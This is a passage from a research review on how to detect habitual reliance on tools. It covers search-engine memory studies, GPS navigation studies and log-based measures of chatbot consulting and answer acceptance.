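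*Development and Validation of a Self-reported Questionnaire for Measuring Internet Search Dependence* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper from the same research group, tested a 12-item questionnaire on two samples of nearly 300 students each. The items cover habitual use, distress when search is unavailable, trust in search results, and use of the internet as an external memory. Despite its name, the habitual-use group is most closely tied to an item about picking key words out of a complex question. That item describes how a practised searcher carries out a search, which people can do even after thinking hard about whether to search at all. The researchers started from criteria for behavioural addiction, as the developers of some AI dependence scales later did, and they set no cutoff score for dependence.

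### The "Google effect" and its replications

*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reports a more famous set of experiments on what people remember when they expect to be able to look it up. Participants typed 40 trivia facts into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the facts, and half believed it would erase them. Later, those who had expected the facts to be saved recalled about 20% of them, compared with about 30% in the other group, according to InThinking. Telling participants to try to remember the facts made no significant difference.

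In another experiment, the computer announced which of six folders it had saved each fact in, using dull names such as "data" and "items". Participants recalled 23% of the facts but 49% of the folders. For 30% of the facts they remembered the folder but not the fact, and for only 11% they remembered the fact but not the folder. The claim that people now remember where to find things instead of the things themselves is based on this result. But the folder test was easier. Participants had to write down the facts without prompts, whereas for the folders they saw part of the fact as a reminder, and with only six folders some of their guesses would have been right.

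Even if these memory results are correct, they are not evidence of a habit of searching. It is often sensible not to memorise something that a computer will keep. Schooler and Storm (2021) reported that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they perceive the saving process as reliable, which is consistent with people sensibly relying on the computer to store it.

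Another of Sparrow and colleagues' experiments comes much closer to measuring habit, because it tested whether people automatically think of computers when they can't answer a question. After a set of hard or easy questions, participants saw words in red or blue and had to identify the colour. In this task, a version of the Stroop test, a word already on someone's mind distracts them from its colour and slows them down. After hard questions, participants took 712 milliseconds for computer words such as "Google" and 591 for general words, a gap of 121 milliseconds. After easy questions, the gap was 44 milliseconds. If this "Google Stroop effect" were reliable, it would suggest that not knowing something can cue people to think of a search engine without deciding to.

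Other researchers have not been able to reproduce the effect. Camerer and colleagues did not find it in a large project, published in 2018, that repeated prominent psychology experiments. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word more than once, changed a number-memory task that ran alongside the colour naming, and used outdated computer terms. The original list had included the now-forgotten search engine Altavista. *No conclusive evidence* (Hesselmann, 2020) therefore repeated the experiment with new words and a design closer to the original.

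In Hesselmann's main analysis of 89 people, participants named the colours of computer words 71 milliseconds more slowly than those of general words after easy questions and 4 milliseconds faster after hard ones, the opposite of the predicted pattern. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Hesselmann also found that the 2011 paper was inconsistent about whether 46 or 69 people had taken part, and that its main result was based on only four of the words. The Google Stroop effect is therefore weak evidence that hard questions automatically make people think of searching. Colour-naming times are noisy, though, and might miss a real searching habit. Of the 78 participants who answered a question about daily life, 57 said they would normally look up a hard question online.

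In *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants in total, and found a moderate average effect. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, where 0.8 counts as large. This wide range is unsurprising because the studies measured very different things, and included smartphone-based memory training for older adults and a comparison of reading exams on screen and on paper. Gong and Yang left out unpublished findings, and their reference list contains neither of the failed Stroop replications. The analysis supports a broad claim that digital tools often affect memory, behaviour and people's confidence in their own minds, but it does not establish that searching becomes automatic.

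### Looking up what one already knows

People also search too little. Storm (2019), in *Thoughts on the Digital Expansion of the Mind*, cites the 2017 experiments and notes that people often choose not to use the internet even when it would probably help them. Participants were more accurate when they searched, yet the baseline group did not look up about a third of the easy questions. Since they were supposed to answer quickly, giving up some accuracy for speed may have been reasonable.

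Storm adds that a person has to think of searching before they can do it. A habit brings searching to mind only when its cue is present, so it could help in some situations and be useless in others. The analyst may paste every two-line email into the chatbot and never think to ask it whether two clauses in a contract contradict each other. Counting how often she consults it would miss both problems, so researchers also need to look at what she consults it about.

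The most useful indicator of habit from the search research is people looking up what they already know. Giebl (2023), in *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, interprets the 2017 experiments as evidence that people do this. Such lookups are informative because they bring so little benefit that someone who weighed them up would seldom bother. But a question being easy for most people does not prove that a particular student knew the answer, since some undergraduates have presumably never learned that a baby goat is called a kid.

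Some of Yu and colleagues' tasks leave less room for doubt, such as simple sums and naming the colour made by mixing white and black. Nearly all of these adults could have answered without help. On a set of such tasks, hardly anyone predicted that they would use AI (an average of 2.3% across five of them), but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it. Some may still have used the chatbot because it was in front of them in a study about chatbots.

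There are also good reasons to look up a known answer. A pharmacist who is sure of a dose may check it anyway, because a mistake could kill someone. Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015) found that internet access made people less willing to answer questions from their own knowledge, according to Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*. Someone who is fairly confident of an answer might choose to give it at once when offline but choose to search when online.

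The indicator is therefore strongest when the person is certain of the answer, a mistake would hardly matter, and searching is no faster than remembering. Suppose the analyst asks the chatbot what "subrogation" means the day after she explained the term to a new colleague. If she does this kind of thing week after week, habit becomes a plausible explanation. A chat log alone could not establish it, because it contains her question but not what she knew when she typed it. Researchers would have to test her knowledge separately and some days in advance, because a test just before she consulted the chatbot would make her stop and think, and a test just afterwards would measure what the chatbot had told her.

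## Satellite navigation: habitual use and the sense of direction

The search experiments lasted from a single session to six days, so they provide little evidence about the effects of long-term use. Many drivers, by contrast, have used satellite navigation for years, and psychologists have tested how well they find their way without it. Researchers usually call both car devices and phone apps GPS, after the Global Positioning System. People who use GPS more tend to learn their surroundings slightly less well, but researchers disagree about why. GPS may weaken people's ability to navigate, or people who navigate badly may use GPS more.

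### Fifty drivers and two virtual mazes

The best-known evidence of lasting harm comes from Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers asked each driver how many hours they used GPS in a typical week, how long they had used it at that rate, and how their use had changed over the years. The researchers used the answers to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers also completed two questionnaires. A seven-item reliance scale covered how often they used GPS in situations such as taking a new route to a place they had visited before. A 13-item dependence scale covered how much they felt they needed it, with statements such as "I feel anxious when driving without a GPS".

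None of these measures concerns automaticity, and "habitual" in the paper's title means only extensive or regular.

The tests distinguished two ways to navigate. One is to build a mental map by learning where landmarks lie in relation to one another, which depends on a brain region called the hippocampus. The other is to learn a series of responses, such as turning left at the church, which depends on another region, the caudate nucleus. Following GPS instructions resembles the second method, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy users to rely less on mental maps even when they had no device.

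In the first virtual maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, and landmarks such as pyramids and a pond surrounded the area. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then changed the pairs but left the objects in place. A participant who had learned that an object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong.

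The second maze had eight paths. Participants collected objects from the four that were open, then had to find the remaining objects once all eight were open. After they had learned to do this, the researchers hid the landscape behind a wall and counted the participants' errors. Participants also drew a map of the maze and described how they had solved it.

Drivers with more lifetime GPS hours did slightly worse in the first round after the paths were paired differently (a correlation of −0.22). They also drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These correlations account for about 5% to 7% of the variation between people. Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as the others. They did no better when the wall hid the landscape, although people who ignore landmarks should have an advantage there. Lifetime driving hours did not correlate significantly with any of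 the scores, so driving time is unlikely to explain these results.

The paper reports 33 correlations between the three GPS measures and eleven maze scores. Nine were statistically significant, all in the predicted direction. Chance alone would produce about two significant correlations, but several of the scores overlap, so the nine results are not independent.

### Thirteen people, three years later

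About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back. They had not planned a follow-up, and only 13 returned, as many participants had moved away or could not be reached. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime showed a less favourable change in their map drawing (−0.52), in the number of landmarks they used (−0.32), and in the second round after the paths were paired differently (−0.68).

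These correlations are much larger than the original ones but much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the largest runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so GPS use might account for anywhere from 1% to 83% of the variation in that change. With 13 people, one or two unusual participants can create a strong correlation or hide one.

The results for map drawing and landmark use are in the same direction in both parts of the study, which makes them more credible, but the results for the first maze are inconsistent. In the original sample, lifetime hours correlated with the first round of the test and hardly at all with the second (−0.22 and −0.08). In the follow-up, hours of use correlated with the second round and not the first (−0.68 and 0.05). An effect on a single ability should not shift between rounds like this, though random error in such a small group could easily produce the pattern.

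Unlike a single test, a follow-up compares people with their own earlier scores, so long-standing differences in navigation ability can't by themselves explain the result. But the GPS use and the change in scores took place over the same three years, so someone whose navigation worsened in the first year could have used GPS more in the next two. The correlations would also look the same if nobody had got worse and light users had improved more than heavy users on their second attempt.

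The results from the 13 drivers are therefore a good reason to run a larger study, but they can't establish that GPS caused a decline or how large any decline was. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions, although they consider a causal effect likely.

### Which came first?

*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two competing explanations. In one, people who let GPS guide them get less practice at navigating and lose some of their ability. In the other, people who already have a poor sense of direction, or who worry about getting lost, use GPS to compensate. Both could be true of someone who avoids practice out of anxiety, loses some ability as a result, and then has more reason to be anxious.

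The explanations predict different things over time. If GPS weakens navigation, the abilities of people who start out equal should diverge as their GPS use diverges, and people assigned to use it for months should get worse at navigating without it. If people use GPS to compensate for a poor sense of direction or anxiety, these should predict a later rise in use, and assigned use should do no lasting harm. If both processes operate, each should tend to reinforce the other.

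Dahmani and Bohbot argued that drivers had not turned to GPS to compensate for feeling they were poor navigators. Their questionnaire suggested this because drivers with more lifetime GPS hours did not rate their sense of direction as any worse (a correlation of 0.07). In the follow-up, GPS use again had no significant correlation with changes in these ratings, but the interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so almost any correlation remains possible.

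People's ratings of their own sense of direction also predicted their ability poorly. The ratings did not correlate significantly with any score in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves higher learned faster but did worse in the second test round. Some bad navigators may not know they are bad, but may still come to prefer GPS because their trips go better with it.

Felt dependence fits the compensation explanation better. Among Dahmani and Bohbot's drivers, it correlated at −0.58 with sense of direction. Topete and colleagues found a nearly identical correlation (−0.56) in 249 young adults, using a different dependence scale. Those who felt more dependent were also more anxious about finding their way. Part of the link may come from the wording, because one of Dahmani and Bohbot's dependence items is about getting lost easily without GPS, which is close to asking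 about sense of direction.

When experiments assign people to use GPS, the results don't depend on who chooses to use it, but most of these experiments cover a single trip. In a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, people who walked routes with GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and drawing the route than people an experimenter had first guided along it. This is evidence that people learn less about a route while GPS directs them, but it doesn't establish that they will be worse at learning the next route without it.

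Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability* and pooled the results of 18. Greater GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the environment (an average correlation of −0.18) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). The average correlation with wayfinding (choosing and following a route to a destination) was 0.07 and not statistically significant. But people had GPS with them during the test in eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review, so these results mostly reflect how well the device works.

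The pooled figures mix single-trip experiments with surveys of everyday use, so they can't settle whether using GPS weakens navigation. Miola and colleagues judged about 69% of the studies to be at moderate or high risk of bias. Only two of the 23 studies measured people more than once. One was Dahmani and Bohbot's. In the other, Fajnerová and colleagues had people spend about three hours a week for three months wearing glasses that displayed GPS directions, and found no significant effect on their wayfinding. This is only weak evidence against the view that GPS harms navigation, because three months is short and Miola and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias.

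*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), a much larger survey, also did not find the expected link. More than 800 American adults completed Dahmani and Bohbot's reliance scale, minus one item, then played a mobile game in which they studied a map, closed it, and steered a boat to a series of goals. Those who relied more on GPS did not take significantly longer routes, and the estimated link was close to zero. The game tests whether people can follow a map they have just seen, whereas Dahmani and Bohbot tested what people learn from moving around. GPS could affect one ability and not the other, but the result makes a broad loss of navigation skill less likely.

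Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, tracked the eye movements of 108 Chinese students. The students saw a building marked on a three-dimensional street map for 15 seconds, then had to find it on a flat, rotated map without the marking. Students who scored higher on GPS dependence were no less accurate and no slower, but they tended to fix their eyes on more points. Across the whole group, this link was weak (0.20) and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It remained significant for city maps (0.25) and among students who played computer games for less than two hours a day (0.46). The researchers interpret the extra looking as a sign of poorer short-term spatial memory. If they are right, the difference was too small to affect the students' accuracy or speed.

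One result supports the view that using GPS weakens navigation skills. According to Topete and colleagues, Ishikawa reported in 2019 that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently, even after accounting for their self-rated sense of direction and spatial abilities such as mentally rotating objects. But the test had only three trials, which makes it unreliable.

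There is good evidence that people learn less about a route when GPS guides them, and that people who doubt their sense of direction feel more dependent on it. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weak. To settle this, researchers would need to measure both GPS use and unaided navigation several times in a large group, or assign people to use GPS or go without it for much longer than three months.

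### Hours, dependence and familiar routes

A driver can use GPS for many hours without feeling dependent on it. Among the 13 drivers who returned to Dahmani and Bohbot's laboratory, reliance scores rose over three years by an average of 5.5 points on a scale from 7 to 35, while felt dependence did not change significantly. Some researchers also ask what people use GPS for and on which trips. Studies of AI can likewise distinguish how much people use it, how dependent they feel on it, and what they use it for and when.

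| What researchers measure | In GPS use | In AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Hours in a typical week | Prompts in a typical week |
| Felt dependence | Anxiety when driving without GPS | Anxiety when working without a chatbot |
| Purpose | Getting directions or checking traffic | Getting a whole draft or checking for errors |
| Familiarity | Use on new and familiar routes | Use on new and routine tasks |

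Familiarity with the route is the most useful of these for detecting habit. A courier who delivers to different streets every day may use GPS for hours because she needs directions. A commuter who turns on spoken directions for a road he has driven for ten years uses GPS far less, but his use is better evidence of habit because he has little need for directions.

Most people say they use GPS less as a route becomes familiar. Topete and colleagues asked about four uses (turn-by-turn directions, planning a route, checking time and traffic, and finding services such as petrol stations) at four levels of familiarity, from never having made the trip to having made it more than ten times. Reported use fell for all four, even among people with a poor sense of direction. Familiarity made the most difference to turn-by-turn directions. These answers suggest that people's use of GPS still depends on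 how much it helps them, though the answers may reflect how people think they use GPS more than how they actually use it.

A diary study found more GPS use in familiar places than one might expect from those answers. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, asked 200 people to report their GPS use at the end of each day for ten days. About 35% of it took place in familiar surroundings, where people used GPS most often to find out how long a trip would take and less often to be shown the route. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about their GPS use did not correlate significantly with their diary entries, which is another reason to be cautious about general questions.

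Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed 895 drivers with an average age of 71. About 12% of the GPS users said they used it for the entire journey on familiar routes. The differences between groups on tests of orientation were not statistically significant, although these drivers should have done worse if their GPS use were mainly a sign of poor navigation. They also drove the most, about 8,500 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for people who did not use GPS. They were more often men and tended to be younger than the other drivers in the survey, and such drivers also used more of the other in-car technology.

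These drivers may have formed a habit of switching GPS on. They may also enjoy gadgets, or drive so much that avoiding one traffic jam a week makes it worthwhile. Morrissey and colleagues did not ask them why they used it. Even a driver who knows a route well can learn from GPS about an accident that morning. Using GPS on a familiar route is therefore a stronger sign of habit when the driver uses it for directions than for traffic information. It is stronger still late at night, on a road with no sensible alternative route.

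### Familiar tasks as a sign of habit in AI use

The AI counterpart of a familiar route is a task a person has done many times and can do well alone. Suppose the insurance analyst has written several hundred letters confirming that a claim has arrived. If she still asks the chatbot how to word each one, habit is a more plausible explanation than it would be for her first letter about an unusual kind of claim. This extends the idea of looking up known answers from single facts to whole tasks. Researchers could adapt Topete and colleagues' questions to ask how often people consult an AI for tasks at several levels of familiarity, then compare the answers with their chat histories.

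The weak point is that an AI may be useful even for a familiar task. It might catch a wrong date in the analyst's letter, much as GPS might warn a commuter about a closed road. It can also do more of the work than GPS can. A driver with GPS still has to drive, so directions lose most of their value once the driver knows the way. A chatbot can write the whole letter, which saves the analyst typing even if she knows what to say. Her skill at the task therefore removes only one of her reasons for consulting the chatbot.

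Researchers should therefore check whether people doing familiar tasks still consult the AI more often when it helps more. The analyst has a reason to request a draft of a two-page routine letter, but much less reason when the letter is a single sentence she could type faster than the request. If she asks equally often in both cases, her familiarity with the task becomes much better evidence of habit.

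## Timing, checking and copying: signs in interaction logs

To tell whether the analyst consults the chatbot as often for one-sentence letters as for two-page ones, researchers also need data on the letters she wrote without it, which her chat history leaves out. The history contains her prompts and when she sent them, but not when she opened a letter, whether she started a draft herself, or what she did with the chatbot's answer. To capture that, researchers have to log her mail program and documents as well as the chatbot.

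Logs avoid the memory errors that affect questionnaires. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which self-reported digital media use correlated at only 0.38 with recorded use. But researchers still have to infer automaticity from the recorded actions. The table gives six measures, with an alternative explanation for each sign of habit.

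| Measure | Habit it bears on | Possible sign of habit | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a task to the first prompt | Consulting | A few seconds, whatever the task | Practised judgement, or a decision made earlier |
| Own attempt before the first prompt | Consulting | Nothing typed beforehand | An attempt on paper or in the person's head |
| Context stability | Consulting | Prompts follow the same time, program or event | A fixed work timetable |
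| Reading time | Accepting | Using an answer sooner than anyone could read it | The person needed only one line |
| Edits after pasting | Accepting | Whole answers left unchanged | The answers were right |
| Checks in other sources | Accepting | No return to the original and no search | The person knew the facts, or checked them elsewhere |

Some of these inferences are safer than others. Nobody can read a 400-word answer in three seconds, so someone who pastes it that quickly hasn't read it yet, though they may read it later in their own document. The same applies to someone who approves an AI agent's proposed action that fast. A long gap before pasting is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the person may have been doing something else. An edit that corrects a policy number suggests that the person compared the answer with the file, but someone could change "Dear Sir" to "Dear Ms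 Okafor" without knowing anything about the case.

Context stability is the hardest of the six signs to interpret. Regular timing may come from a timetable rather than a habit, and Stojanovic and colleagues suggest that very strong habits might carry over more easily to new contexts. Someone who prompts a chatbot at all hours and from every program could therefore have no habit or an unusually strong one.

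### Forty prompts a week

Suppose Marta and Idris both answer tenants' complaints for a city council, and each sent 40 prompts to the same chatbot last week, one per complaint. Marta typically sent hers seven minutes after opening the complaint, when she had written about 100 words of her own reply. Idris typically sent his after six seconds, before he had written anything.

The log supports the conclusion that Idris does not start a reply before he consults the chatbot. It also supports the stronger conclusion that he often decides to consult the chatbot without weighing everything in the complaint, because many complaints run to two pages and he could not have read them in six seconds.

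He may still have decided to use the chatbot. If he has handled two thousand complaints, the subject line "Boiler broken again" may be enough for him to recognise a type of letter that the chatbot drafts well. Even a decision that quick would make the use deliberate. He may also have read the complaints on his phone on the way to work, or decided on Monday to use the chatbot for all of them.

Faster responses alone don't show that an action has become more habitual. Buyalskaya and colleagues list them among the features of automatic habits, but they also describe an experiment in which researchers trained some rats to press levers for 20 days and others for 60. The rats trained for longer pressed faster, but the two groups were about equally insensitive to a fall in the reward's value, which is a standard test of habit in animals.

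The seven minutes don't prove that Marta has no habit, either. Her cue may be getting stuck, but the log measures time from when she opened the complaint. If she switches to the chatbot within two seconds whenever a sentence goes wrong, she could be consulting it as automatically as Idris might be. Researchers could look for this by measuring the time between her last pause or deletion and the prompt, although she may also use a pause to consider whether to ask.

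It would also help to know how many complaints each of them answered without the chatbot. If Idris received 200 complaints and quickly decided that 160 needed only a line or two, which he wrote himself, his speed looks like practised judgement. If he received 40 and prompted the chatbot for every one, even those that needed only "Thank you, we have fixed it", habit becomes more plausible, though he could still be following a rule.

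### Frequency, duration and felt automaticity

The German smartphone study, *Zooming in on Smartphone Habits*, compared phone logs with how automatic people felt their phone use was. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, how long people used their phones predicted felt automaticity more consistently than how often they used them, both between people and between different moments for the same person. Felt automaticity was related to sessions and longer episodes of use, but not to brief glances.

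This is surprising, because glancing at a phone seems a typical automatic act. Perhaps people don't notice their glances well enough to rate them, whereas someone who has scrolled for half an hour has had time to realise they never meant to. If so, the ratings may reflect how a session continued more than how it began.

The finding is a good reason not to use the number of prompts as a stand-in for how automatic chatbot use feels, but it doesn't make session length a good measure of the habit of consulting. The analyst pastes in an email in two seconds, and if chatbot use resembles phone use, such quick acts may be the least likely to feel automatic to her.

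### How well context predicts use

Researchers can also study habit without asking people how their actions feel. If a cue prompts an action, then knowing the context should help to predict whether the person will act. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) applies this idea to records of gym visits and of handwashing in hospitals. Buyalskaya and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person:

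P(Yₜ = 1) = exp(β₀ + β·Sₜ) / [1 + exp(β₀ + β·Sₜ)]

Yₜ is 1 if the person acts on occasion t and 0 if not. Sₜ is a list of facts about that occasion, such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. The weights β determine how much each fact raises or lowers the predicted probability, and β₀ sets the starting level. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights, so it sets the weights of many unhelpful facts to zero.

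The researchers set aside about 15% of each person's data and tested the model on it. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an occasion when the person acted than to one when they did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Buyalskaya (2021), a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the work, compares two gym members who went 10 and 9 times in the same month. The first member's visits were much more predictable, with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.55 for the second. The average AUC was 0.77 for 30,110 gym members and 0.78 for 3,124 hospital workers.

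The researchers also tracked how each person's predictability rose over time and fitted a curve like the one Lally and colleagues had used for self-ratings. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the gym habit took about six months to form on average, and the handwashing habit took a few weeks. In the thesis, the curve fitted well for only 45% of gym members and 33% of hospital workers, so such estimates leave out most of the people in the data.

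The hospital data are the better model for AI use, because sensors registered every time a worker entered or left a patient's room, including the times when the worker did not wash. For the analyst, each new email would be an occasion and pasting it into the chatbot would be the action. Several of the hospital variables have close counterparts:

- The time since the start of a shift becomes the time since she started work.
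- Whether a worker washed on the last occasion becomes whether she pasted in the last email.
- A worker's past washing in a particular room becomes how often she has pasted in emails from a particular sender.

Buyalskaya and colleagues required at least 1,000 occasions per hospital worker. At forty emails a day, the analyst would reach that number in 25 working days.

The program she was using just before is another likely cue. In *Social Media Use is Predictable from App Sequences*, Peters, Chi and colleagues (2024) recorded every app that 99 Android users in the United States opened over 14 days. A neural network used the previous 20 apps to predict whether the next would be a social media app, with an AUC of 0.78. Predictions from the last app alone had an AUC of 0.67. AUCs for individual users ranged from 0.52 to 0.91 and were almost unrelated to how often each person opened social media.

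Models trained on one person's data did little better than guessing when applied to anyone else, which suggests that people have different cues. The analyst may open the chatbot after her mail program, while a colleague opens it after a spreadsheet. A researcher who looked for the same sequence in everyone would miss one of these habits.

### Predictable but not necessarily automatic

Neither project measured automaticity. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that goal-directed use can be predictable too, and they did not compare their scores with people's own reports of habit. The thesis calls highly predictable behaviours candidates for being habitual, which fairly describes what the method can find.

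Another problem is that the models use past behaviour as well as context. How often a hospital worker had washed their hands in the previous shift was the strongest predictor, and it raised the predicted probability of washing for every worker in the data. But unlike a doorway, past washing is not a cue, and, as with app use, past behaviour can predict future behaviour without any habit. Researchers studying AI use should therefore test how much cues such as the preceding program improve the predictions of a model that already includes past use. Peters and colleagues propose a similar score, based on how much a person's location improves the prediction.

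The method also fails for people who nearly always act. LASSO needs enough examples of both acting and not acting, so Buyalskaya and colleagues left out hospital workers who washed their hands on more than 80% or less than 20% of occasions. A study of AI use that copied this rule would exclude the analyst if she pasted in 38 of her 40 daily emails, and would lose some of the people most likely to have a strong habit.

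The evidence that predictability reflects habit is mixed. More predictable gym members responded less to a programme designed to increase attendance, as expected if habit made them less sensitive to rewards. But a nurse who is free only on Mondays and Thursdays would also be predictable, and couldn't easily go more often. The thesis also compares people with themselves over time, and reports that unusual weather affected their attendance no less once they had become predictable. However, weather may be a poor measure of how rewarding a gym visit is.

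### Copying a chatbot's planted errors

To study how people accept answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, they recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them a chatbot with errors planted in its answers. The participants had three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

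- They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a plausible but wrong ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 errors, such as stating that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had "particulates".
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 20 false details, including wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city.

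The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors if questioned. They measured overreliance by how many errors remained in a participant's summary or travel plan, or by how much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to reduce each stretch to a short list of numbers, and grouped similar stretches into 154 clusters. They kept 54 clusters whose overreliance scores were similar in data they had held back, and 18 of those had significantly high or low scores. They then examined typical stretches from the clusters by hand and described five patterns.

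The first pattern was in copying. While planning the trip, people in the high-overreliance clusters copied and pasted 5 to 6 times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Those in the low-overreliance clusters did so 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers scored the task. They counted how many of the 20 errors reached the final plan, so anyone who pasted more text would tend to bring in more errors, however carefully they had read it.

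Editing differed in a similar way when people summarised the article. High overreliance went with scrolling quickly to a prominent part of the page and then copying or pasting a long block, while low overreliance went with clicking on particular places, typing and deleting.

In the ranking task, seven people in a high-overreliance cluster switched between the chatbot and the task 3 to 4 times in ten seconds, apparently looking up one item at a time. Another 17, with low overreliance, read the chatbot's answer and then ranked a series of items without going back to it. In other settings, people who switch often might be comparing an answer with its source. A log therefore has to include what people did after each switch, because checking and copying can produce similar numbers of switches.

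The fourth pattern is the closest to attempting the task oneself. About 17 seconds into the summary or trip task, some people scrolled through the task page without touching the chatbot, apparently reading. This pattern never appeared in a high-overreliance cluster. Several people with low overreliance also said they had an outline in mind before they used the chatbot's text, which makes the researchers' interpretation more credible.

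The last pattern is the most useful warning against building a detector that treats long pauses as proof of effective checking. Nine people with high overreliance paused for a long time during the ranking task, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window. Their follow-up questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", yet they ended up accepting the chatbot's wrong ranking. One participant reported that the chatbot was convincing when they disagreed with it. These people overrelied on the chatbot after hesitating and arguing, which is quite different from accepting its answers out of habit.

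### What the experiment can tell us about habit

The researchers told participants to use the chatbot, so the experiment provides no evidence about the habit of consulting one. It also lasted a single session of about an hour and a half, and the researchers didn't measure participants' existing habits. Someone who copies six paragraphs in a minute might do so every day at home, or might be doing it for the first time because the 15 minutes are running out. The researchers acknowledge that low motivation and lack of expertise could also lead to copying.

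They describe frequent copying as "System 1" thinking, which is fast and takes little effort, and careful editing as the slower, analytical "System 2". They inferred these states from participants' actions and from the strategies participants described after each task, so the experiment did not test whether the labels are right. In a pilot, they asked people to think aloud, but some stopped talking and others found that it made the tasks more demanding.

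Actions are also linked to errors only loosely, because the researchers gave every stretch of a task the participant's overreliance score for the whole task. Someone with a high score might have been pasting a correct museum address in the stretch they examined. The researchers had too little data to build a reliable detector, and they left measures of how long people examine an answer and how quickly they accept it to future work. This experiment therefore did not test reading time, which is still a promising measure of acceptance.

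### Passive requests and passive use of answers

*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes asking for help from using the answer, which is close to the distinction between consulting and accepting. Students on a university web programming course spent 20 minutes building a to-do list app with a chatbot's help. The researchers logged the students' messages, code edits and copying, then divided the records of 79 students into 427 segments, each about one programming concept.

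The researchers rated the request and the use of the answer in each segment as passive, active or constructive. For example, pasting the assignment's instructions into the chatbot was a passive request, and copying its code unchanged was a passive use. A request can be judged partly from its wording, but judging how the answer was used also requires looking at the code edits. The researchers agreed on 84% of the requests but only 72% of the uses, which suggests that use is harder to judge even with a detailed log.

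Both parts were passive in 44% of segments. In 46%, the two parts received different ratings, so a log of requests alone would often give the wrong idea of what students did with the answers. One student repeatedly pasted in the instructions but then wrote the code independently.

Students also tended to stay passive. A segment that was passive in both parts followed another such segment 102 times, which is 5.84 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. This resembles the carry-over in the experiments on search engines and chatbots, but those experimenters randomly assigned people to start with or without the tool, and Jin and colleagues did not. If some students are passive throughout and others never are, passive segments will follow one another even if no segment influences the next. The students' self-reported motivation, confidence and awareness of their own learning did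 not explain who was passive, but other lasting differences might.

Just before the activity, students took a test on the concepts it was meant to teach. They then relied on the chatbot in much the same way for concepts they already knew as for those they did not. This would be expected if their use of it had become habitual and no longer depended on how much it helped them. However, the test had only one multiple-choice question per concept, and a student who can recognise the right answer may still need help to write the code. With a 20-minute limit, copying may also have been a sensible way to finish.

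Jin and colleagues left out another 11 chat logs because the students had copied code from somewhere else, presumably a general-purpose chatbot. In the course chatbot's log, such a student could look like someone who hardly used AI. The researchers noticed the copying only because they had also recorded what appeared in the code editor.

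## Wording: what prompts reveal about habitual use

People who consult an AI out of habit may write shorter, blunter and more uniform prompts than people who decide each time. In January, for example, the insurance analyst typed "Hello, could you please suggest an outline for a report on last year's flood claims?" In June she just pasted in an email and pressed enter. A company that stores chat histories could look for such prompts without surveying users. Researchers would also need stored prompts to test whether this is true, since people seem to remember their prompts as longer than they were.

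Each person's prompts become more uniform with practice. But the evidence that they become shorter or blunter is mixed, and the studies so far have not measured whether the person consciously decided to ask the AI.

### Fewer instructions and fewer courtesies

Šekrst and Karlić (2026) began *How To Do Things With Prompts* from a similar intuition, having noticed their own prompts becoming terse and commanding. They compared 1,000 English-language ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations users had chosen to share publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

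Courtesies such as "please" appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. Direct commands also became rarer, falling from 34.1% to 28.0%, so the drop in courtesy doesn't simply reflect a more commanding tone. More people left the instruction out. Sentence fragments rose from about 4% of requests to 9%, and raw input, meaning text pasted in with no instruction, rose from about 4% to 8%. Among requests to carry out a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Later messages such as "Continue" account for some of this decline, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

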